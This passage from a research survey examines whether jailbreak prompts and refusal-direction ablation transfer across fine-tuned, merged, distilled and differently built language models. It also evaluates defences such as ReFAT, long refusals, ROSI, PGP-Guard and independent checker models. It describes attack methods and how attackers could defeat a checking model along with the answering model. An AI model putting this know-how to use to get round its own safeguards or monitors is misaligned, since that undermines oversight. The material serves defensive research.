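| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 9.0% |
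| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 9.8% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 21.8% |

Prompts found on the release were between a third and just over half as successful as prompts found on the descendant itself. An attacker who has never had access to the private model can therefore still find prompts that jailbreak it, but these work much less often than prompts found with access.

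These rates are low partly because GCG often failed on the releases, where it succeeded on 24% to 72% of the requests. Dividing the transfer rates by these figures gives the share of successful prompts that still worked after fine-tuning, which ranges from 36% in Llama 3 to 56% in Qwen2.5. In most families, fine-tuning stopped at least about half of them.

That is a large loss for such light training. Each fine-tune was a single pass through the data, which took about 45 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model. The descendants still refused nearly all plain harmful requests. Perhaps many of the suffixes barely worked on the released model, so a small change to it stopped them. Prompts from AutoDAN, which searches for readable text instead of gibberish, survived better in seven of the eight families, where 42% to 79% still worked. In Llama 2 7B, only 34% did.

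The light training also limits what these figures can predict. Heavier fine-tuning on harmless data can remove much of a model's resistance to jailbreaks, as Du, Fan and colleagues found after ten passes through their data. A prompt may then succeed on a descendant because the descendant is easier to jailbreak in general, whether or not it inherited the particular weakness.

### Prompts found on other models

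Tan and colleagues also tried each release's GCG prompts on the descendants of other releases. Prompts from the release a descendant was built on consistently transferred better than prompts from other releases. This result is their main evidence for inheritance.

Suffixes found jointly on Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna succeeded 40.2% of the time on descendants of Llama 2 7B Chat, but averaged 9.2% on descendants of the other seven releases. Prompts found on each of those seven releases averaged 21.5% on that release's own descendants. This comparison probably understates the advantage of shared ancestry, because searching on two models at once tends to find more general prompts than searching on one. On DeepSeek's descendants, however, the joint suffixes did slightly better than prompts found on DeepSeek itself.

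The result for Llama 2 13B is the most striking evidence that the success of this kind of attack depends more on shared weights than on a shared developer. The model has the same developer and generation as Llama 2 7B but was pretrained separately, and the joint suffixes succeeded on its descendants only 0.6% of the time. The two models split text into the same tokens, so tokenization can't explain the failure. GCG works relatively poorly on Llama 2 13B's descendants even when run on them directly, but prompts from their own release still succeeded 9.4% of the time.

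Because these experiments begin with aligned releases, they can't determine whether prompts transfer because of the shared pretraining or the shared safety training.

### Predicting which prompts carry over

If whether a jailbreak prompt still works after fine-tuning depends on features that the release already has, the release's activations should help predict which prompts will work. Tan and colleagues tested this with linear probes. They labelled each prompt by whether it worked on a fine-tuned descendant, trained the probes with labels from four descendants, and tested them on the fifth. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy reached about 75% at roughly the fifteenth layer and stayed there in later layers. Accuracy was similar when the fifth descendant specialised in mathematics and the other four did not. The other releases showed the same trend.

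The probe was built without access to the fifth descendant, so the result is good evidence that descendants of one release tend to fail on the same prompts. It is weaker evidence that the probe detects anything specific to inheritance. A prompt is labelled transferable only if it works on both the release and the descendant. If the data included prompts that had already failed on the release, the probe could score well partly by detecting those. It might also detect prompts that are strong enough to work on many models.

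Another result makes it more plausible that the prompts are strong against models in general. Prompts developed with the help of this signal succeeded on 63% to 89% of requests on the release's own descendants. They also often succeeded more than 60% of the time on descendants of other releases, even though the signal came from a single family. Using prompts on their own family still usually gave the best result, but prompts from Qwen 7B worked better on a descendant of DeepSeek than on one of Qwen 7B. Prompts from Llama 2 13B averaged only about 37% success on other families.

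Whether a jailbreak prompt transfers therefore seems to depend less on shared ancestry when the prompt is stronger. Chang and colleagues found the same with human-written templates. The templates that worked best on one model worked nearly as well on models from other pretraining runs.

Further training of the descendant reduced the success rate of the strengthened prompts only moderately. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, lowered the rate by 5 to 13 percentage points. Storing the weights at lower precision made little difference. The attack also succeeded 52% to 64% of the time on descendants of two 70-billion-parameter Llama releases, but Tan and colleagues had fine-tuned these only with LoRA, a lighter method. How well the prompts would work after full fine-tuning at that size is unknown.

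The weaknesses also carry over to models merged from several fine-tuned versions of one base model. Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, found that a single jailbreak suffix could work on many merges built on the same base model but transferred much less well to merges built on a different one.

### Similarity without shared ancestry

A jailbreak prompt may transfer between models because their internal representations are similar, rather than because of shared ancestry itself. Angell and colleagues tested this explanation with 20 open models and 33 jailbreak attacks in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026).

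In the study, transfer depended on how similarly the two models represented harmless prompts and how strong the jailbreak was on the source model. If the study had measured similarity on jailbreak prompts instead, two models that both complied might have looked similar just because they were about to give similar answers.

Angell and colleagues' measure of transfer is not directly comparable with the transfer success rate. They first select the prompts that are strong on the source model, then average how well those prompts do on the target, so a weak attack on the source doesn't lower the result.

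The correlation between similarity and transfer could still come from a common cause, such as shared safety data. To test for a causal effect, Angell and colleagues made models more similar through distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. In each of three pairs, they trained the student only on the teacher's answers to harmless instructions. The similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for a Gemma 2 teacher and a Qwen2.5 14B student, and by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. These increases are sizeable, since pairs of the original models rarely scored above 0.5.

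Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then transferred better to the teacher, although the student had not been trained on the teacher's responses to harmful requests. This held for an existing set of jailbreaks and for new ones found on the student. Two models can therefore come to share more weaknesses even if they were built on different bases.

Two details complicate the interpretation. Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, while transfer kept improving. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas jailbreaks depend on the whole model. The students also trained on 5,120 of their own refusals, to stop the distillation from weakening their safeguards. This might have made them harder to jailbreak, so that only the more powerful prompts still counted as strong on the source model. Such prompts transfer better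 anyway. Training a student on the same refusals and its own harmless answers, without a teacher, would show how much of the improvement came from the refusal training.

Distilling a larger Llama 3 model into a smaller one from the same family hardly changed how similar the two were. The smaller model may already have been as similar as its size allowed.

Prompts that give the model a persona transferred far more often than prompts that encode the request in a cipher. Angell and colleagues argue that this is because persona prompts exploit representations of ordinary language that many models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models.

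If they are right, ancestry could matter most for ciphers. A persona that works on a descendant is weak evidence of inheritance because it may work on nearly any model, whereas a successful cipher is stronger evidence because an unrelated model is less likely to have the same weakness. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 8B's weakness to encoded requests persisted under three different kinds of safety training.

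### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

Prompts can exploit similarities between models whose internal axes are completely different. Edits generally can't. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the difference with a simple model. Let φ(x) be a network's activation for an input x, and let w be the vector that turns it into an output:

f(x) = w·φ(x)

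Suppose a second network has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and output vector Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input has the same effect on both outputs. But if an attacker adds the same vector δ to both networks' activations, the first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), which can be completely different.

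For example, suppose the first network has the activation (3, 1) and the output vector (1, 0), so its output is 3. The second network stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, so its activation is (1, 3) and its output vector is (0, 1), which also gives 3. Adding (−2, 0) to both activations lowers the first network's output to 1, but the second network's activation becomes (−1, 3) and its output stays at 3.

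If Q is a random rotation, the best attack on the first network is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. The average size of its effect on the second network is about √(2/πH) times its effect on the first, where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, this is 1.2%. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, but the estimate helps explain why Chang and colleagues found that an unrotated refusal direction from another pretraining run had almost no effect.

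Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Small changes to the images that fooled one classifier usually fooled the others too, while changes to the activations rarely did. Changes to first-layer activations occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much there.

The language-model experiments used soft prompts, which are sequences of learned vectors placed before the request. These vectors need not correspond to words, so an ordinary user can't type them. Soft prompts optimised on one of eight separately developed models rarely made any of the others more harmful, even when the models used vectors of the same length.

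Within a family, by contrast, soft prompts transferred consistently. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama 3 model with three billion parameters on three datasets, saving checkpoints along the way, which gave them 13 closely related models. Many prompts worked as well on a new model as on the one they came from, and prompts transferred even between models fine-tuned on different datasets.

The average cosine between two models' activations for the same text was above 0.9 within the family and below 0.05 for separately developed models. Centered kernel alignment, which ignores rotations, was above 0.99 within the family but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for separately developed models. Two models with similar representations along different axes would be expected to have high centered kernel alignment and a cosine near zero.

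Soft prompts were somewhat unreliable, because their success varied a lot between attempts, even on the source model. Still, the contrast between related and unrelated models is clear, and it matches the results for refusal directions.

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models that combine an image encoder with an existing language model. They searched for a text jailbreak suffix on two of these models at a time and tried it on the other 14. A single suffix could succeed every time on one model and never on another. There was some sign that suffixes transferred better between models built on the same language model, while sharing an image encoder made little or no difference. These results are consistent with inheritance, but they vary so widely that it is hard to say how much a shared language model helped.

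In earlier work, by contrast, image jailbreaks failed to transfer between such models. The later version of the study, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, attributes this failure to how images enter the model. Text enters as discrete tokens, but each model converts images into activations through its own adapter, so a manipulated image acts more like an edit to the activations than like a prompt.

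Tan and colleagues report that jailbreak prompts transfer less well after PGP-Guard, a defence that rearranges a released model's weights before fine-tuning without changing what the model computes. This result doesn't fit the simple theory, because two networks that compute the same function should fail on the same inputs.

### Refusal in models with a different architecture

If prompts transfer between unrelated models because the models represent refusal similarly, researchers should be able to match their refusal directions even when the models work very differently. Bosco and Srinivasan tested this in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* by moving refusal directions from transformers into models that process text mostly or entirely without attention. One was Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary instead of looking back at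 earlier tokens.

They aligned the two models' activations with a rotation, as Chang and colleagues did between pretraining runs. They then rotated the transformer's refusal direction, removed it from the other model, and counted how often harmful requests produced unsafe answers. With directions from Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Model edited | Before | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
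|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, at its state-space layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, at its attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction raised unsafe answers to 41.5%, so the borrowed direction worked just as well. The result for RWKV-6, which also passes information forward without attention, is less convincing because a random direction produced more than half of the increase. In Zamba2, which combines attention with state-space layers, the edit mattered mainly at the state-space layers.

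However, two models' refusal directions may be easier to align than their representations in general. The researchers fitted the rotation to harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between these groups is large in both models, so the best rotation will tend to align it. The successful edits show that this difference helps control refusal in both models, but not that the rest of their representations align as well.

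Tests on unfamiliar categories of harm partly answer this concern. The researchers trained a harm detector on the transformer and rotated it into Falcon-Mamba. On the hardest category, which they had left out of training, it scored 0.75, against 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own detector, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two detectors also found the same categories hard. When the researchers fitted the rotation to activations from mismatched prompts, the transferred detector did no better than chance.

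Defenders can also use the shared structure. With only a few labelled prompts for the new model, a transferred direction detected 74.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 62.8% for a direction computed from those labels alone. Both wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts.

Refusal can thus have a similar internal form in models that share neither a base nor an architecture, so inheritance is not the only possible explanation when two models refuse in similar ways. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that this internal similarity can help jailbreak prompts transfer. But Bosco and Srinivasan did not test whether the same prompts work on both models in a pair, and Chang and colleagues found that models with equivalent refusal directions can still fail on quite different prompts.

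### How much ancestry adds

An edit made for a released model should work unchanged on a lightly fine-tuned descendant, but an unrelated model needs a rotation fitted to its own activations.

How much a shared base helps jailbreak prompts transfer depends on the attack. Sharing a pretraining run helped only modestly with the human-written prompts that Chang and colleagues tested. The relative advantage was larger for gibberish suffixes, which had an average success rate of 21.5% when they came from the model's own release, compared with 9.2% when they were found on Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna. With the strongest prompts, most of the success carries over to other model families, so knowing the target's parent adds less.

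Even a modest difference in success rate can matter when an attacker can make several attempts. If five prompts each had an independent 21.5% chance of success, at least one would work 70% of the time, compared with 38% if each had a 9.2% chance. Both figures are probably too high because real prompts from one source tend to fail together, but a low success rate per prompt still offers limited protection.

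Ancestry may matter more as models become harder to jailbreak. When developers train a model against the prompts that work on almost every model, the remaining weaknesses are more likely to be specific to that model and its descendants. Results from the two families that best resisted direct GCG attacks give this some support. Prompts from a family's own release were about 16 times as successful as prompts from unrelated models on descendants of Llama 2 13B, and about nine times as successful on descendants of Llama 3 8B. They were less than twice as successful on descendants of Baichuan2, the easiest family to attack directly. Qwen2.5 doesn't fit the pattern, since it was fairly easy to attack directly but resisted prompts from unrelated models almost completely.

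## Reducing shared weakness in systems built on one base model

Many AI systems have one model that answers and a second that checks the request or the answer. If both come from the same base model, a prompt that defeats the first may be more likely to defeat the second too. The share of attack prompts that get through the whole system is

P(both fail) = P(answering model fails) × P(checker fails, given that the answering model fails)

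If the answering model fails on 20% of prompts and the checker misses 75% of those failures, 15% of all prompts get through. Developers can reduce the answering model's failures by making refusal harder to disable, which is the focus of most published work. They can reduce the checker's misses by making the two models less alike.

### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) propose ReFAT in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly removed the refusal direction from the model's activations on harmful requests and trained the model to refuse anyway. They recomputed the direction every four steps because training keeps changing it. ReFAT needs about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning, but much less computation than searching for new attack prompts at every step.

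They expected this to help against prompts as well as edits. In an earlier experiment, they had taken successful prompts from four jailbreak methods and reset the activation along the refusal direction to its usual level for plain harmful requests. Most of the jailbreaks then failed. As with the jailbreak vectors, however, pushing the model towards refusal could also stop jailbreaks that work by other means.

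Yu and colleagues tested three chat models on 400 harmful requests. For comparison, they also trained each model on the same data without removing the direction:

| Model | Extra training | Harmful answers after ablation | Harmful answers under GCG | Harmless but risky-sounding requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 53.3% | 27.1% | 97.2% |
| | Ordinary refusals | 50.8% | 28.3% | 96.4% |
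| | ReFAT | 10.4% | 13.3% | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 85.6% | 63.5% | 92.4% |
| | Ordinary refusals | 70.0% | 57.5% | 88.4% |
| | ReFAT | 21.1% | 16.6% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B | None | 92.8% | 61.4% | 89.2% |
| | Ordinary refusals | 44.2% | 54.7% | 88.4% |
| | ReFAT | 18.8% | 11.6% | 88.7% |

ReFAT greatly reduced the success of both ablation and GCG, while ordinary refusal training hardly affected GCG's success. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. Mistral refused more harmless requests after ReFAT, but ordinary refusal training had the same effect. Over-refusal may be worse than measured, because the training data included 150 requests from the same collection as the 100 test requests.

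Some GCG prompts still worked on the ReFAT version of Llama, often by getting it to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because they computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions. If a company built its answering model and its checker on this version, both would start with the same weakness.

A newer experiment gave less favorable results. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also trains models against simulated ablation, each time choosing the layer where ablation does the most damage. This training reduced ablation's success rate from 93% to 49%. In models already defended with SEAM, the rate fell from 80% to 64%, and in those defended with TAR, it fell from 76% to 55%. Training against ablation helps, but anyone who has these models' weights can still attack them easily.

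### Longer refusals

Refusals with varied openings seem to make a model depend less on one direction. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) changed the whole refusal, not just its opening, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*. Each of their 4,289 training refusals contains a neutral overview of the topic, then a statement declining the request, then the reason for declining. They fine-tuned three chat models on a mix of these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions.

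They then tried every candidate refusal direction and kept the one whose removal reduced refusal the most while leaving the answers coherent. After ablation, the original Llama 2 7B Chat refused 20.7% of harmful requests, compared with 92.7% for the retrained version. The figures were 15.1% and 90.9% for Qwen2.5 3B, and 13.6% and 96.7% for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

Some of the gain may come from the extra safety training, because the comparison is with the original chat models rather than with models trained on short refusals to the same requests. In the ReFAT experiments, ordinary refusal training alone halved the success of ablation on Gemma.

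The scoring is also a little generous. An answer counts as a refusal if a judge model classifies it as safe, so a model that gives only the neutral overview and never declines could still be counted as refusing. The judge was Qwen2.5 14B, which is from the same family as two of the models it judged. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, refusal rates were between 89% and 95%, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the result.

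Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that long refusals spread the safety signal over more dimensions, so that ablation leaves harmful and harmless requests further apart. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, ablation shrank the distance between the two groups by 38% in the original model and by 13% in the retrained one. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because in Llama 2 the retrained model refused far more often than the original even though its distance after ablation was smaller (61 versus 83).

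Timing might be part of the explanation. A model that opens with an overview doesn't need to decide whether to refuse by the end of the prompt, which is where the attacker measures activations to find the refusal direction. Measuring them later in the answer might give the attacker a more useful direction.

The training lowered general knowledge scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. The researchers did not measure refusals of harmless requests. They acknowledge that users may dislike the longer answers and that jailbreak prompts may still work.

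### Strengthening the existing direction

In rank-one safety injection, or ROSI, the developer amplifies the refusal direction instead of spreading refusal across several. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, compute the direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests and add it permanently to the weights, with no further training. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the new matrix is

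W' = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

where ŝ is the refusal direction with length 1, w̄ is the average of W's rows, and α sets the strength. For an input x, this adds α(w̄·x)ŝ to the output. The number w̄·x is just the average of the entries in the original output Wx. If that output is (3, 1), the average is 2, and with α = 0.1 the edit adds 0.2ŝ. If the output is (−3, 1), the average is −1 and the edit adds −0.1ŝ, which pushes away from refusal. The size and even the sign of the push therefore depend on the input.

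The edit raised the refusal rate for harmful requests in all nine chat models tested. The largest increase was in Yi 6B, from 81.3% to 99.5%. The edit also lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak prompts from 90.7% to 36.7% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 14.8% to 1.8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

The edit made small models refuse more ordinary requests. Qwen2.5 0.5B answered 98.6% of them before the edit and 91.4% after. These were everyday instructions, so refusals could increase more for harmless requests that sound harmful. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests mostly changed by less than a point, although the score on one reading test fell by up to 4.4 points.

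ROSI gives no protection against ablation of the same direction. Everything it adds to a matrix lies along ŝ, so ablating ŝ removes all of it:

(I − ŝŝᵀ)W' = (I − ŝŝᵀ)W

If an attacker ablates the refusal direction from a model modified with ROSI, they get exactly the same model as if they had ablated it from the original. ROSI can make jailbreak prompts less effective, but it doesn't prevent this edit, which works across related models.

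### When someone else fine-tunes the protected model

The published tests of these three defences measure each model without further fine-tuning, so it is unknown how much protection would remain after another company fine-tunes it. Much of it may be lost, since fine-tuning on a few thousand harmless examples can remove much of an aligned model's resistance. ReFAT is a LoRA fine-tune on about 10,000 examples, so later training of similar size might undo much of its protection.

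ROSI has the advantage that a company can apply it last, after its own fine-tuning. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried this on the Dolphin models, whose developers had trained them to ignore safety. These models gave too little refusal signal to measure, so the researchers computed the direction while a system prompt told the models to refuse, then removed the prompt. Refusals rose from 50% to 86% in a model built on Qwen2.5 3B and from 65.8% to 100% in one built on Llama 3.1 8B.

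The repaired Llama model was still easy to jailbreak. Persona prompts from the DAN collection succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3% before the repair. Applying ROSI to both the answering model and the checker would strengthen refusal in both but would not make them less alike.

### Hiding the changes made to a public parent

PGP-Guard is meant to stop jailbreak prompts prepared on a public model from working on a private model that a company has built from it. Tan and colleagues found that common defences do little against their strengthened prompts, which succeeded on 62.6% to 89.0% of requests across eight model families. A filter for unnatural text stopped none of them. The prompts still succeeded on 48.0% to 66.8% of requests against circuit breakers, which train a model to disrupt its own harmful representations, and on 16.4% to 33.8% against PGP-Guard.

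With PGP-Guard, the company applies a secret, random change to the public model's weights before fine-tuning, which leaves the model's outputs the same. The change reorders the units inside each layer's small network and rescales the weights inside each attention head so that the effects cancel out. PGP-Guard doesn't monitor anything while the model runs.

The reason this works is not obvious. Both changes cancel within a layer, so the residual stream and the refusal direction stay the same. Before fine-tuning, every prompt that breaks the public model also breaks the protected one, so the protection must arise during fine-tuning. Reordering alone shouldn't matter, because training the reordered model should give the same result in a different order.

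Rescaling weights can change how fine-tuning affects a model. Suppose an attention score is the product of two weights, both equal to 1, and the company changes them to 10 and 0.1. The product is still 1, but gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so a step that would have raised the product from 1 to 1.02 now raises it to about 2. The optimizers that developers normally use would reduce this difference but not remove it, so fine-tuning may move the protected model further from its parent. However, Tan and colleagues found that changing the learning rate or the length of fine-tuning, without PGP-Guard, hardly affected transfer, which counts against this explanation.

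The defence had little effect on normal use. Accuracy on school mathematics was 29.3% with it and 28.3% without it. The share of valid generated code fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on one set of programming tasks and from 100% to 96.1% on another.

An attacker who knows how PGP-Guard works but not the secret change it makes can try to guess that change. Tan and colleagues tested this by applying random changes to the public model, fine-tuning the result, and preparing prompts on it. On models built on Llama 2 7B, the best of ten guesses for each task succeeded 22% to 25% of the time, compared with an average of 18.2% without guessing. For DeepSeek 7B, guessing raised the success rate from 31.2% to between 34% and 38%. Each guess took about 12 hours on a graphics processor, so knowing the method gives an attacker little advantage.

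Tan and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the protected model's weights could probably closely approximate the secret change. Such an attacker could also search for jailbreak prompts directly on the protected model. The tests cover only attackers who prepare their prompts without querying the protected model, and nothing in the design makes that model harder to jailbreak by trial and error.

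In a system with a checker, a company could make a different secret change to each component before fine-tuning. Nobody has tested whether the components' failures would then overlap less.

### A checker from a different base

The most direct way to make two components less alike is to build them on different base models. The pretraining comparison by Chang and colleagues gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose an attacker has 100 prompts that each break the answering model at least nine times in ten. The number that also reliably break a second model depends on how the two are related:

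| Second model | Prompts that also break it, out of 100 | Joint failures as a share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 75 | 17% |
| Different run, same data | 61 | 13% |
| Different run, different data | 59 | 13% |
| If failures were unrelated | 22 | 5% |

The last row uses the estimate that about 22% of all prompts reliably break a typical model. Changing the base removes 19% of the joint failures if the data stays the same and 22% if the data changes too. This is only about 30% of the reduction we would see if the models' failures were completely unrelated.

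Changing the base model helps less against the strongest jailbreak prompts, which work almost as well on models from other training runs, so it would do little to stop an attacker who uses only those prompts.

Less closely related base models might help more, since the bases discussed here all came from one family of one-billion-parameter models. Training the components on different safety data might also help, mainly against jailbreak types that only one component's data covers.

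Developers can build the checker on another developer's base model, which avoids the expense of pretraining a second one themselves. Chang and colleagues cite 15,000 processor-hours for each run of a seven-billion-parameter model.

### Why a checker may behave differently

All the models in that comparison answer requests or refuse them. A checker performs a different task, so its failures may overlap with the answering model's less or more than the table suggests.

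An adversarial suffix in a jailbreak prompt can't divert the attention of a checker that reads only the answer. If the checker also reads the prompt, the suffix might affect both the checker and the model that wrote the answer.

A checker has to recognise harm rather than refuse requests, and models seem to represent harm and refusal separately. A prompt that only suppresses refusal might therefore get past the answering model but not the checker. Disguising the harm could get a prompt past both models, especially if they inherited the ability to recognise harm from the same base.

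Finally, an attacker who knows about the checker can search for prompts that defeat both models at once. The comparison used prompts fixed in advance, so the joint failure rate under such a search could be much higher.

### Guards and judges that share a base with the models they check

Guards often share ancestry with the models they check. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes guards fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and another based on Gemma 2. It includes the Mistral guard partly because that guard belongs to the same family as a model it studies.

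In research on defences, too, some judges share a base model with the models they score. One of the three judges that Yu and colleagues used to score Llama 3 8B was Llama Guard 2, which is fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B. Tan and colleagues used a judge built on Llama 2 13B Chat, and some of the models it judged descend from the same release. They had two people read 50 answers that the judge had marked as successful jailbreaks, and all 50 at least engaged with the harmful request. That check would find answers wrongly marked as jailbreaks, but a shared weakness would more likely make a judge miss harmful answers, and the sample didn't include any that the judge had missed.

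No published experiment appears to test whether a guard and a model fail together more often when they share a base. The nearest results leave the question open. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), attack prompts generated with Llama 3.1 8B got past four guards about 82% of the time on average. Two of the guards were Meta's Llama Guard models, but OpenAI's moderation service let the most prompts through, so a shared family was evidently not the main cause of the failures.

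*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) shows that such measurements depend heavily on the attack, so a guard that seems to fail independently under one attack may not do so under another. A genetic search for prompts got past an eight-billion-parameter guard in 3% of attempts. A search run by a language model got past it in 19%, despite trying far fewer candidates. Only three attempts succeeded under both searches, while 55 succeeded only under the language model's search.

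*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, in ordinary question answering, models used as judges overrate less accurate models, especially those from the same developer or family, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. This gives some reason to worry that guards overlook harmful answers in the same way, but it doesn't show that they do. Researchers could test this directly with Chang and colleagues' models. They could build some guards from the answering model's own base and others from another run's base, train them all on identical data, and count how many successful jailbreaks each one misses.
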